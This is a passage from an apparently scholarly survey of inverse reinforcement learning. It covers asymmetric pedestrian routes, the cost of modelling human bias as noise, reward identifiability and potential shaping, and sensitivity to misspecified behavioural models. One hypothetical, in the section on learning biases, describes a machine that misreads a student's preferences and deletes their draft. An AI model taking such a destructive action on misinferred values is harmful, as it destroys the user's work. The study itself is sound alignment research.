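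Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, tested this symmetry with more than 550,000 walks that a phone app recorded over a year from 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. Most walks differed substantially from Google Maps' suggestions, so people were probably not just following their phones. The researchers excluded walks more than 80% longer than the shortest route, to leave out sightseeing and exercise. They then looked for pairs of points 200 to 250 metres apart that the same person had walked between at least 50 times, with at least 20 walks in each direction.

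If people's choices were symmetric, a test at the 5% level would find a difference between the two directions for about 5% of the pairs. It found one for 32% of the pairs in Boston and 24% in San Francisco.

Habit could explain some of this, since someone might pick a route out and a route back almost at random and then keep to both. Bongiorno and colleagues therefore also combined the walks of different people, whose random habits should mostly cancel out, and still found significant differences. This test is not quite conclusive, because it treats every walk as an independent choice. If a few people made most of the walks between two points, their habits could still skew the totals.

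Hills could also explain the asymmetry, but only if steepness matters in itself, so that one steep block is worse than two gentle ones with the same total climb. All routes between the same two points have the same net climb, so reversing direction changes each route's total ascent by the same number of metres. If people dislike every metre of climbing equally, the odds of choosing each route stay the same in both directions. San Francisco, the hillier city, also had the smaller share of asymmetric pairs. Bongiorno and colleagues couldn't rule out other reasons, such as people going out in daylight and returning in the dark, because they knew nothing about the walkers or their errands.

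Their own explanation is that people prefer streets that point towards their destination. In their model, each street has a penalty equal to its length times the angle between the street and the straight line to the destination, with some random noise. In one example, the pedestrian's route is 3 metres longer than the shortest route, which is 935 metres, but has a much lower total of these angles. The angles change on the return trip, so a route that looked direct on the way out can then look roundabout.

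Bongiorno and colleagues compared the direction model with one in which people try to take the shortest route but misjudge the length of each street at random. The direction model gave the higher probability to 68% of walks between points 150 metres apart. This share fell with distance, to 53% at one kilometre. They suggest that people rely on direction when it is easy to do so and pay more attention to distance when a mistake would matter more.

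A researcher can make the recursive logit fit these walks by letting a street's reward depend on where the person is going, as Zhao and Liang did for taxis. The asymmetry then becomes part of the reward, as if pedestrians enjoyed facing their destination. Some may enjoy it, but if direction is just a quick substitute for measuring distance, a navigation app that maximises this reward will send people on longer walks with no benefit to them. The loss in the example is only three metres, so the case matters more as evidence about the model than as a practical problem. It shows that even on short walks through a familiar kind of network, people deviate from the shortest route in a pattern that independent shocks on symmetric streets can't produce.

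### What it costs to assume the wrong errors

To measure how much a bias distorts the inferred reward, a researcher has to know the true reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people by starting from the Bellman equation of a perfect planner and changing one part of it at a time.

| Simulated bias | Change to the planner |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Chooses by a softmax and expects to do so later |
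| Illusion of control | Believes that outcomes are more, or less, predictable than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Gives good outcomes too much, or too little, probability |
| Prospect bias | Feels large rewards less than proportionally, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopia | Discounts too heavily, or looks only a few steps ahead |
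| Hyperbolic discounting | Gives extra weight to immediate rewards |

The observer started with the set of possible rewards and updated the probability of each one after watching the simulated person. The score was the *log loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the observer's final probability for the true reward, so lower is better. Chan and colleagues ran this test in 20 small random decision problems, on an icy grid with holes, and in a simulation of a driver changing lanes.

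When the observer wrongly assumed that a biased person was merely noisy, its inferences were worse than if it had not watched the person at all. This can happen because a wrong model makes the observer confident in the wrong reward. On the icy grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away to notice. The observer infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, and becomes more confident each time the person repeats the walk.

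The noisy person in these simulations foresees their own errors, whereas the driver in the recursive logit expects to benefit from the shocks. The recursive logit would probably have done no better, though, since its shocks aren't biased in any direction either.

The researchers were more surprised that an observer who knew the bias exactly could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This happened for at least one setting of every type of bias except prospect bias. In the lane-changing task, the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing, with a log loss of 1.38 compared with 1.39 for guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This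 brought the log loss down to 0.69, which means the typical probability the observer gave to the true weight rose from 25% to 50%.

The walker from earlier shows why. Suppose the observer knows that the far reward is worth 10 and wants to know the value of the near one. A perfectly patient walker continues to the far reward whether the near one is worth 3 or 6, so the observer can't tell which it is. A walker with present bias stops only if the near reward is worth more than 5. If this walker stops, an observer who knows about the bias can conclude that the near reward is worth more than 5. An observer who assumes a patient walker concludes that it is worth more than 10, which is wrong if it is worth 6.

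Bias can also make people harder to understand. Chan and colleagues compared perfect rationality with the most informative setting of each bias, but many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. They also gave the observer a perfect description of the bias, which nobody has for a real person. Their results with imperfect descriptions are more useful in practice. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who treated the errors as noise. The same was true of an observer who mistook heavy discounting for looking only a few steps ahead, or the reverse.

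### Writing the bias into the model

These results support replacing the recursive logit's planner with a biased one and inferring the reward as before. Evans and colleagues did this for present bias and false beliefs. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does it for biases in what people pay attention to. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites several attempts to separate people's goals from their mistaken beliefs about how the world works.

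A smaller change is to keep the softmax and adjust its noise. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate rationality coefficient for each feature of a task, because a person demonstrating a task to a robot may attend to some features and neglect others. The coefficients differ between a person's first demonstrations and later ones that the robot requests, but the reward stays the same. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to human ratings of language model answers. It adjusts the coefficient for each response, because distrusting every answer to a misleading question would also discard the answers of raters who were not misled.

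A larger μ can limit the damage from a bias by making the observer learn less from a suspect choice, but it can't reverse that damage, because choosing an option still counts in its favour for any positive μ. The observer can conclude from the walker's stop at the 6 that the 10 may be worth more only with a model in which people sometimes take the worse option because it is closer.

The observer also has to pick the right bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, but works through the last nights and still misses it. An observer who explains everything by present bias might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that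 conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Learning the bias along with the reward

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They treated the demonstrator as a *planner*, a rule that turns a description of the surroundings and a reward into a policy. They trained a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does, and could then search for the reward that made the network produce the demonstrator's behaviour.

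Inferring both the planner and the reward from behaviour requires assumptions, because a sufficiently strange planner can make any reward fit any behaviour. Shah and colleagues always assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, and they tried two further assumptions separately. In one method, the observer knows the true reward in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This method therefore first trains a network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

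They tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. The *overconfident* demonstrator overestimates the probability of each move's most likely outcome. The table gives the reward that a machine earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four columns of results come from neural networks.

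| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, assume near-optimal | Exact soft planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive present bias | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy, otherwise unbiased | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
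| Noisy, naive present bias | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy, overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 tested | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the demonstrator's planner worked better than assuming one. Much of the advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy, because each fixed assumption did badly when it got this wrong. The assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal was still essential. Without initial training on a perfect planner, the second method earned 2.6% of the maximum instead of 86.4%.

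The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the network with an exact calculation that uses log-sums, as the recursive logit does. For an optimal demonstrator, this calculation earned 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and that for the foreseeable future machines will need some knowledge of specific human biases. Networks that plan more accurately would change the balance between inaccuracy and benefit.

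The same column contains the best evidence for ignoring bias. The exact planner did not model present bias or overconfidence, but it earned at least 87% with every biased demonstrator who was not also noisy, and it failed badly with several noisy ones. In these mazes, then, being wrong about the noise did more harm than being wrong about the bias, which seems to contradict Chan and colleagues.

The explanation is probably the task. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes perfect planning can identify that square. The machine can then earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying, without knowing the value of anything else. Chan and colleagues scored the observer on finding the exact reward, which is a much stricter test. Ignoring bias is therefore safest where people eventually get what they want, even by an odd route.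 A machine that learns from the walker who stops at the 6 won't reach the 10, because the walker never does.

Both studies used simulated people with one or two simple biases. Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that there was still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether someone chose badly because they couldn't find the best option or because they had false beliefs. Most standard methods assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct on average. Methods that never estimate transition probabilities also make this assumption, but it is easy to miss in them.

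Rawat and Rust cite two exceptions: a study of professional tennis that attributes players' poor choices to distorted beliefs, and a set of laboratory experiments in which people didn't update their beliefs as probability theory requires. Shah and colleagues assume that some rewards are known, and tennis meets that assumption because the researcher can safely assume that both players want to win. But knowing a player's errors on the court may not help much elsewhere. Someone who misjudges where to serve may still estimate driving times accurately, and Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

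## What choices can reveal about rewards

Knowing a person's biases still wouldn't be enough to learn their rewards. Even if people had no biases and chose exactly as the recursive logit describes, an observer who had watched them long enough to know every choice probability couldn't work out their rewards without further assumptions. Economists call this a problem of *identification*, the question of whether unlimited data would determine a quantity if the model were true.

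### One missing number for every state

Write Q(s,a) for the reward of action a plus the discounted soft value of what follows. The softmax formula gives

$$\mu \ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Choices therefore reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how much information is missing in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions in each, the observer has nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the data supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state.

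Choices also don't reveal the noise scale, μ. A driver with μ = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0 for two roads takes the better road 73% of the time, and so does a driver with μ = 2 and rewards of 2 and 0. This doesn't matter for a car with one passenger, because doubling every reward leaves the best road the same. It does matter if the car has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose these two drivers share the car, and the first prefers the river road while the second prefers the expressway. If the car sets μ to 1 for both, it will infer that their preferences are equally strong, although the second driver's is twice as strong.

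### A perfect fit with the wrong reward

Cao and colleagues prove that the missing numbers can take any values at all. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

$$r(s,a) = \mu \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

then produces exactly the observed policy, with v as its soft value. Setting v = 0 everywhere gives the reward μ ln π(a|s), which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. The driver it describes never looks ahead, because the rest of the trip is always worth nothing.

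All the rewards that fit one policy differ from each other by *potential shaping*. Shaping gives each state a number h(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

With every move, the driver gains the potential of the new state and gives up the potential of the old one. Without discounting, the potentials along a route cancel, except those at its two ends. For example, if drivers enjoy each metre of descent exactly as much as they dislike each metre of climb, height has the same total effect on every route between two places, so it doesn't influence which one they take. Even watching them drive to a hundred different destinations wouldn't reveal this preference. But it would matter if a car had to choose between a restaurant on a hill and one in the valley.

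The three-route network from earlier shows when this ambiguity matters. Link A leads straight to the destination, while link B leads to a junction where links C and D begin. The table compares the true rewards with two other sets of rewards that fit the same choices. One is shifted by a potential of −1 at the middle junction, and the other is the trivial estimate. All three use μ = 1.

| | True rewards | Shifted rewards | Trivial estimate |
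|---|---|---|---|
| Link A | −3 | −3 | −1.55 |
| Link B | −1 | −2 | −0.24 |
| Link C | −1 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Link D | −2 | −1 | −1.31 |
| Share taking B today | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Share taking B if C closes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share taking B if roadworks halve its cost | 86% | 91% | 81% |
| Share taking B if it leads straight to the destination | 88% | 73% | 79% |

The three rewards give the same predictions for today's traffic and for the closure of link C, but different ones if the city changes link B itself. If the city extends B to the destination, B's drivers no longer need C or D, and the prediction depends on how much of B's appeal came from the road itself and how much from the links after it. Today's choices reveal only the sum of the two. The trivial estimate attributes all of B's appeal to the road, so it predicts no change.

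Choices can also fail to reveal how rewards depend on chance events. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action. The bridge in the earlier example was open half the time, with a reward of −1 if open and −9 if closed. A driver who has to decide before knowing whether it is open cares only about the average of −5, so an observer can't tell from drivers' choices whether the reward varies or is always −5. If the city then kept the bridge open all the time, an observer who had assumed a constant −5 would badly underestimate how many drivers would use it.

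### Supplying the missing numbers

Most applied work avoids the problem by assuming a form for the reward. The Borlänge model has four weights for thousands of links, and no combination of travel time, turns and a fixed penalty per link can reproduce an arbitrary potential at each junction. The data then usually determine the weights relative to μ. But if drivers also care about something the researcher left out, such as height, the formula can't represent it.

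A more flexible remedy is to use an *anchor action* in each state, which is an action whose reward the observer already knows. Suppose the observer of the three-route network knows that D has a reward of −2. Drivers at the middle junction take D with probability 0.269, so the junction's soft value must be −2 − ln 0.269 = −0.687. If the observer also knows the reward of A, the same calculation gives the soft value of the origin, and the observer can then calculate the rewards of B and C.

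The inferred rewards are correct only if the anchor is correct. Economists often set the reward of doing nothing, or of some other standard option, to zero. If the observer here wrongly sets D to zero, the calculation gives C a reward of +1 and B a reward of −3. The model still fits every choice perfectly, but it describes drivers who enjoy C and find B as unpleasant as A. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous".

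A 2026 study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues uses a fairly natural anchor. Readers can stop at any episode, and the study gives stopping a reward of zero. This lets the researchers separate readers' enjoyment of an episode from readers' hopes for later ones. The estimates would be wrong if stopping at a cliffhanger is unpleasant in itself, because the model would count the wish to avoid that feeling as enjoyment of the next episode.

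Some IRL researchers instead assume that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot had to move after researchers disabled two of its legs. A method that only imitated the original behaviour failed completely, while one that separated a state-based reward from the potential found a new way to crawl. The assumption rules out penalties attached to actions, such as the annoyance of a left turn. It also isn't always enough to identify the reward. On a chessboard where every move goes to a neighbouring square of the other colour, an observer can add c to the reward of every white square and subtract c/γ from that of every black one without changing behaviour. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for recovering a state-based reward.

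### Watching people in two environments

Cao and colleagues' main remedy is to observe choices made under the same reward in two environments with different transitions or discount factors. Each environment has its own unknown soft values, but subtracting one set of equations from the other cancels the shared rewards and leaves linear equations for the soft values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

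In the three-route network, the log odds of B over A are now 1.313, which equals the reward of B plus the value of the middle junction, minus the reward of A. Suppose the city extends B to the destination and the log odds rise to 2. The middle junction no longer affects the log odds, so its value must have been 1.313 − 2 = −0.687, as before.

This works well only if the environments are very different. With 600 trips before and 600 after the extension, the standard error of the junction's estimated value is about 0.16. Suppose instead that the extension is open only 5% of the time, and that drivers learn whether it is open only when they arrive. The change in the log odds is then a twentieth as large, and the observer must multiply it by 20 to recover the value. That also multiplies the sampling error, so the standard error rises to about 2.8, four times the value. Cao and colleagues warn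 that statistical errors in the estimated policies make this kind of instability a practical concern.

Some differences between environments don't help the observer, however large they are. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the observer can't rule out that change. For example, the hundred destinations didn't help because the same height potential leaves choices unchanged on every trip.

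The observer must also be sure that the reward stayed the same. A driver observed before and after a road opens may have changed jobs in between, and may take months to learn the new road. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead considers several demonstrators who act in different environments but share one reward. That assumption is reasonable for pilots who all want to land safely, but less so for commuters. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper proves that if the environments vary enough, a learned reward can carry over to new ones even when the data don't fully determine it.

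A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. For example, a visitor might choose how to spend each evening of a week in a city. Nothing follows the last evening, so the visitor's choices then reveal how much better one option is than another for that evening alone. Choices on the evening before also reflect where each option leaves the visitor for the last one, which provides the missing comparison between states. Cao and colleagues prove that such choices can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the value of each final state, and the visitor can reach the states in enough different ways.

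### Predictions that survive

An observer who can't determine the reward may still be able to predict what would happen in a changed environment, if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, developed a general way to check which predictions meet this condition. They applied it to firms that enter and leave a market and to farmers' use of land, and in both cases found that the data determine some predictions but not others.

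The closure of link C was a prediction of the first kind. Removing an option doesn't change the potentials attached to the others, so they still cancel. A planner can therefore use the trivial estimate to predict the effect of closing a road, although the estimate is wrong about every link in the network. Predicting the effect of a toll is also safe if the observer knows how much it reduces the driver's reward, because it subtracts the same known amount from every candidate reward. Predicting the effect of halving the cost of link B is unsafe because the observer doesn't know what that cost is.

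Data that don't determine a prediction exactly may still limit its range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the lowest and highest predictions consistent with the data. Suppose the observer knows that A has a reward of −3 and that nobody enjoys driving on any link. The reward of B must then lie between −2 and 0, so between 73% and 95% of drivers would take B if it led straight to the destination. This range is wide, but it is narrow enough for a planner who only needs to know whether most drivers would use the extended road.

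### Two attitudes to risk behind one frequency

So far, choices between two options in a single state have at least revealed the difference in value between them. But researchers often want to know what produces that difference, such as how much a person dislikes risk, and the same choice frequency can fit two very different answers. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that in standard random utility models, a more risk-averse person can be more likely to choose the riskier option.

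Take a choice between 4 for certain and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal chances. A common formula for the utility of an amount x is

$$u(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha x}}{\alpha},$$

where a higher α means more aversion to risk. With μ = 1, the softmax gives these results:

| Risk aversion α | Probability of taking the gamble | Certain amount worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 5.0 |
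| 0.2 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 32% | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 36% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.3 |

As α increases, the probability of gambling falls at first and then rises back towards one half. It rises because the utilities of all the larger amounts move closer together while the shocks stay the same size. Without the shocks, a very risk-averse person would never take the gamble, but the difference in utility between the options is so small compared with the shocks that the choice is almost random.

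An observer who sees someone gamble 36% of the time can't tell whether α is 0.2 or 0.77. If a helper could sell the gamble for 2, it should refuse for a person with α = 0.2 and accept for a person with α = 0.77. Offering 2 for certain instead of 4 would distinguish them, because the first person would gamble 63% of the time and the second 41%. But this works only if μ is the same for both questions and the observer knows it. Apesteguia and Ballester find the same problem with preferences about time.

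The reversal comes from where the model puts the noise. If the person's α instead varied from moment to moment and they always took the better option, a general increase in α could only make them less likely to choose this gamble.

### Measuring how carefully people choose

An observer can measure μ by giving people a task whose reward is already known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), measured it separately for different kinds of feedback. People may demonstrate a task clumsily but be good at saying which of two attempts is better, so a single μ for both would be wrong.

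In the simulations, people moved around a grid whose coloured squares had different rewards. The observer first fitted μ to five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then used this μ to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces. When people were very noisy, fitting μ worked much better than setting it to 1, and almost as well as knowing the true value.

Setting μ too low did more harm than setting it too high. Under the true reward, someone choosing between two options picks one that is worse by 1 with probability 0.27 if μ = 1, but only 0.018 if μ = 0.25. An observer who sets μ too low, and so assumes people are very careful, will therefore all but rule out the true reward after a single mistake, while one who sets it too high only learns more slowly. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the side of assuming too much noise.

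They also tested simulated people with biases that the observer didn't know about. Fitting μ helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared only about the best moment, but not with optimists. Even where it helped, the observer often did much worse than one who knew the bias. A softmax with the right μ could closely reproduce the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, but it could do so about equally well under every candidate reward, so a good fit did not show that the observer had found the right one.

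The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on μ. Careful people reveal the most by demonstrating a task, since each demonstration selects one path from a huge number. People whose choices are very noisy reveal more by comparing two well-chosen paths, because their demonstrations stray into parts of the grid that provide little information about the reward.

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people, who controlled a moving figure that tended to slip. Fitting μ improved what the observer learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is small, and the method relies on people pursuing an assigned goal as carefully as their own, though they may be more careful with one than the other.

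People may also be more careful in some situations than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single noise scale with one that varies by state. One person's choices can't separate reward from noise in this model because, as before, the formula contains only their ratio. If a driver picks evenly between two roads at night, the roads may be equally good or the driver may be tired. Lerner therefore considers several people who share a reward but find different situations difficult. If drivers who are alert at night strongly prefer one of the roads, the first driver's even split looks more like noise. Lerner recovered the right values in one small simulated example but did not test the idea on human data.

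### How long people take to decide

Response times provide information about preferences that choice frequencies don't. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proposed using this pattern to infer preferences without assuming a particular distribution for the noise.

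Suppose a driver finds the expressway better by 1 on 73% of mornings, and the river road better by 5 on the other 27%, when she has a child to drop off. On average the river road is better by 0.62, but fitting a softmax to how often she takes each road gives an estimate that the expressway is better by about μ. If she hesitates before taking the expressway but turns onto the river road at once, an observer has reason to doubt that estimate.

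GPS traces don't record hesitation, and people also decide quickly out of habit. A smoker who regrets smoking may reach for a cigarette without pausing. Response times can show how strong an impulse was at the moment of choice, but not whether the person would endorse it.

### Dropping the behavioural model

All these remedies assume that people choose by a softmax with a positive μ. Without that assumption, even the direction of a preference is unknown, because reversing the sign of every reward and of μ leaves every probability in the recursive logit unchanged. The choices of a driver who tends to pick what they like would also fit a driver with the opposite preferences who tends to pick what they dislike.

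Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They suppose that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, and wants to split this policy into a reward and a planner. For a driver who always takes the faster road, at least three explanations fit:

- The driver wants to save time and plans well.
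- The driver wants to waste time and plans so badly that they always do the opposite.
- The driver wants nothing and simply follows a fixed rule.

Any other reward also fits the person's behaviour if paired with a strange enough planner. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. Acting cautiously doesn't protect a machine either, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

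Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward can run one on the other to get the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards and follows it. A few more turn it into a reward for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that just collects that reward. These empty explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
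3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. The true reward and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. A sensible account of a person is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and did so more for chocolate than for wine.

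The first three steps are close to a proof. The one gap is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that any reasonable language can express a minus sign or a fixed rule briefly. They offer the fourth step only as a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But the third step is a serious problem even without the fourth, because a machine that can't tell a reward from its opposite may do the worst thing possible.

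Examining how someone reached a decision can help reveal their motive when the action alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. If Alice were a program, calculating the odds from the cards would point to the first motive, and analysing Bob's behaviour would point to the second. If she were human, an observer would first have to know which of her brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

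### What people assume about each other

Christiano, who argued that better prediction can't separate a person's wants from their mistakes, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He points out that human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped, not from a rational agent with some noise added, and that it isn't clear what a perfect version of a person would do. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimizes, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn. He doubts that writing down a model of human imperfections would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

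Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they say what counts as a mistake. Even a few ordinary ones rule out many possible rewards. If people usually take the better of two options when the choice is easy and the stakes are clear, we can rule out that the driver wants to waste time. If people mostly care about results rather than about performing each action for its own sake, we can also rule out a reward for doing whatever one does. Shah and colleagues made such an assumption when they treated demonstrators as close to optimal.

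This reply seems right to me as far as driving is concerned.

Nearly everyone accepts that drivers would rather arrive sooner, other things being equal, so assuming this carries little risk. People agree less in other cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Evans and colleagues' judges split almost evenly over whether the walker preferred donuts or the café.

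## How far a wrong behavioural model distorts the inferred reward

People who agree that drivers want to arrive sooner will still disagree about exactly how drivers choose, so the behavioural model is certain to contain some error. The argument for the recursive logit therefore needs its fifth premise, that a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a biased person's choices as merely noisy was worse than not observing the person at all, but many of the simulated biases were large.

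Two theorems on smaller errors seem contradictory but are compatible, because they use different definitions of a harmful error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a softmax model can be quite wrong about people and still identify what is best for them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward.

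### Which errors are harmless

In both papers, people choose by some rule g, which turns their true reward r* into a policy. The observer sees this policy, with unlimited data, but assumes a different rule f. The observer therefore settles on a reward r̂ that satisfies

$$f(\hat r) = g(r^*).$$

The assumed model f is *robust* to g if, for every true reward r*, the inferred reward r̂ is close enough to r* both when people follow g and when they follow f. The model f must also be able to produce every policy that g produces, since otherwise no reward would fit the data.

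The 2023 paper defines "close enough" in two ways. Under the lenient test, r̂ and r* need only have the same optimal policies, so that a machine maximising r̂ does what is best for the person. Under the strict test, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine can't carry out the best policy and has to settle for another. Two rewards pass the strict test only if they differ by a positive scale factor or by changes that can't be detected from choices, such as potential shaping.

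The model of perfect choice tolerates no error, even on the lenient test. An observer who uses it assumes that the actions a person chooses in each state are exactly the best ones. If the chosen actions differ from the best ones in any state, the observer is wrong about which actions are best.

The Boltzmann-rational model does much better on the lenient test. It passes whenever people give every action some probability and take the best action most often in every state. The most frequent action is then best under r* by assumption, and best under r̂ because a softmax gives the highest probability to the best action. The two rewards therefore agree on the best action in every state, even if the observer is badly wrong about how much better it is than the others.

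This tolerance covers noise of almost any shape, but not a bias that changes which action someone takes most often. It therefore excludes the regretful smoker and the walker who stopped at the reward of 6 on 73% of walks. Under the strict test, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong noise scale μ.

### Why the recursive logit tolerates less

The 2023 paper places maximum causal entropy, and therefore the recursive logit, somewhere between perfect choice and Boltzmann rationality. The proof for the Boltzmann-rational model does not carry over to the recursive logit, because under the recursive logit the most frequent action can be a worse one.

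Suppose a route to the left is worth −2, and a road to the right forks into two routes worth −2.3 each. With μ = 1, the fork raises the value of the right-hand road by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, from −2.3 to −1.61. In the recursive logit, 60% of drivers turn right, even though the best route is on the left.

A wrong behavioural model can reverse the inferred ranking of routes. Suppose drivers are Boltzmann-rational and choose between one left-hand route, worth −2.3, and two right-hand routes, worth −2 each. About 57% of drivers turn right and split evenly at the fork, so 43% take the left route and 29% take each of the others. An observer who uses the recursive logit concludes that the left route is better by 0.39. If one unit of reward is worth four minutes, a car that maximises the inferred reward takes the left route and wastes 72 seconds on every trip.

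An observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If drivers follow the recursive logit and 60% of them turn right in the first example, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the right-hand road is better. The two models differ only in whether drivers count the benefit of later shocks, but that difference is enough to make the observer recommend the wrong road.

The maximum causal entropy model is still robust to some other rules, but only if people act as the model would for some reward with the same optimal policies as their own. Skalse and Abate could not describe this condition intuitively. In a sense, the model is robust to as many rules as the Boltzmann-rational one. Both can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and both leave the same facts about the reward undetermined, so each rule that one model is robust to has a counterpart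 for the other. The Boltzmann-rational model ranks higher because the rules it is robust to are easier to recognise in people. In their longer paper of November 2024, Skalse and Abate keep the theorems but no longer rank the two models in their conclusions, and describe both as robust to several forms of misspecification.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one, so the 2024 sensitivity paper measures the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Euclidean distance is unsuitable because doubling every reward can move the reward function a long way without changing anyone's preferences, while a very small reward function is close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

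The paper instead uses the *STARC distance*, which Skalse and other colleagues introduced in 2023. It first replaces each reward r by r°, the smallest reward that differs from r only in ways that choices can't reveal. It then scales both results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them:

$$d(r_1, r_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{r_1^\circ}{\lVert r_1^\circ\rVert} - \frac{r_2^\circ}{\lVert r_2^\circ\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

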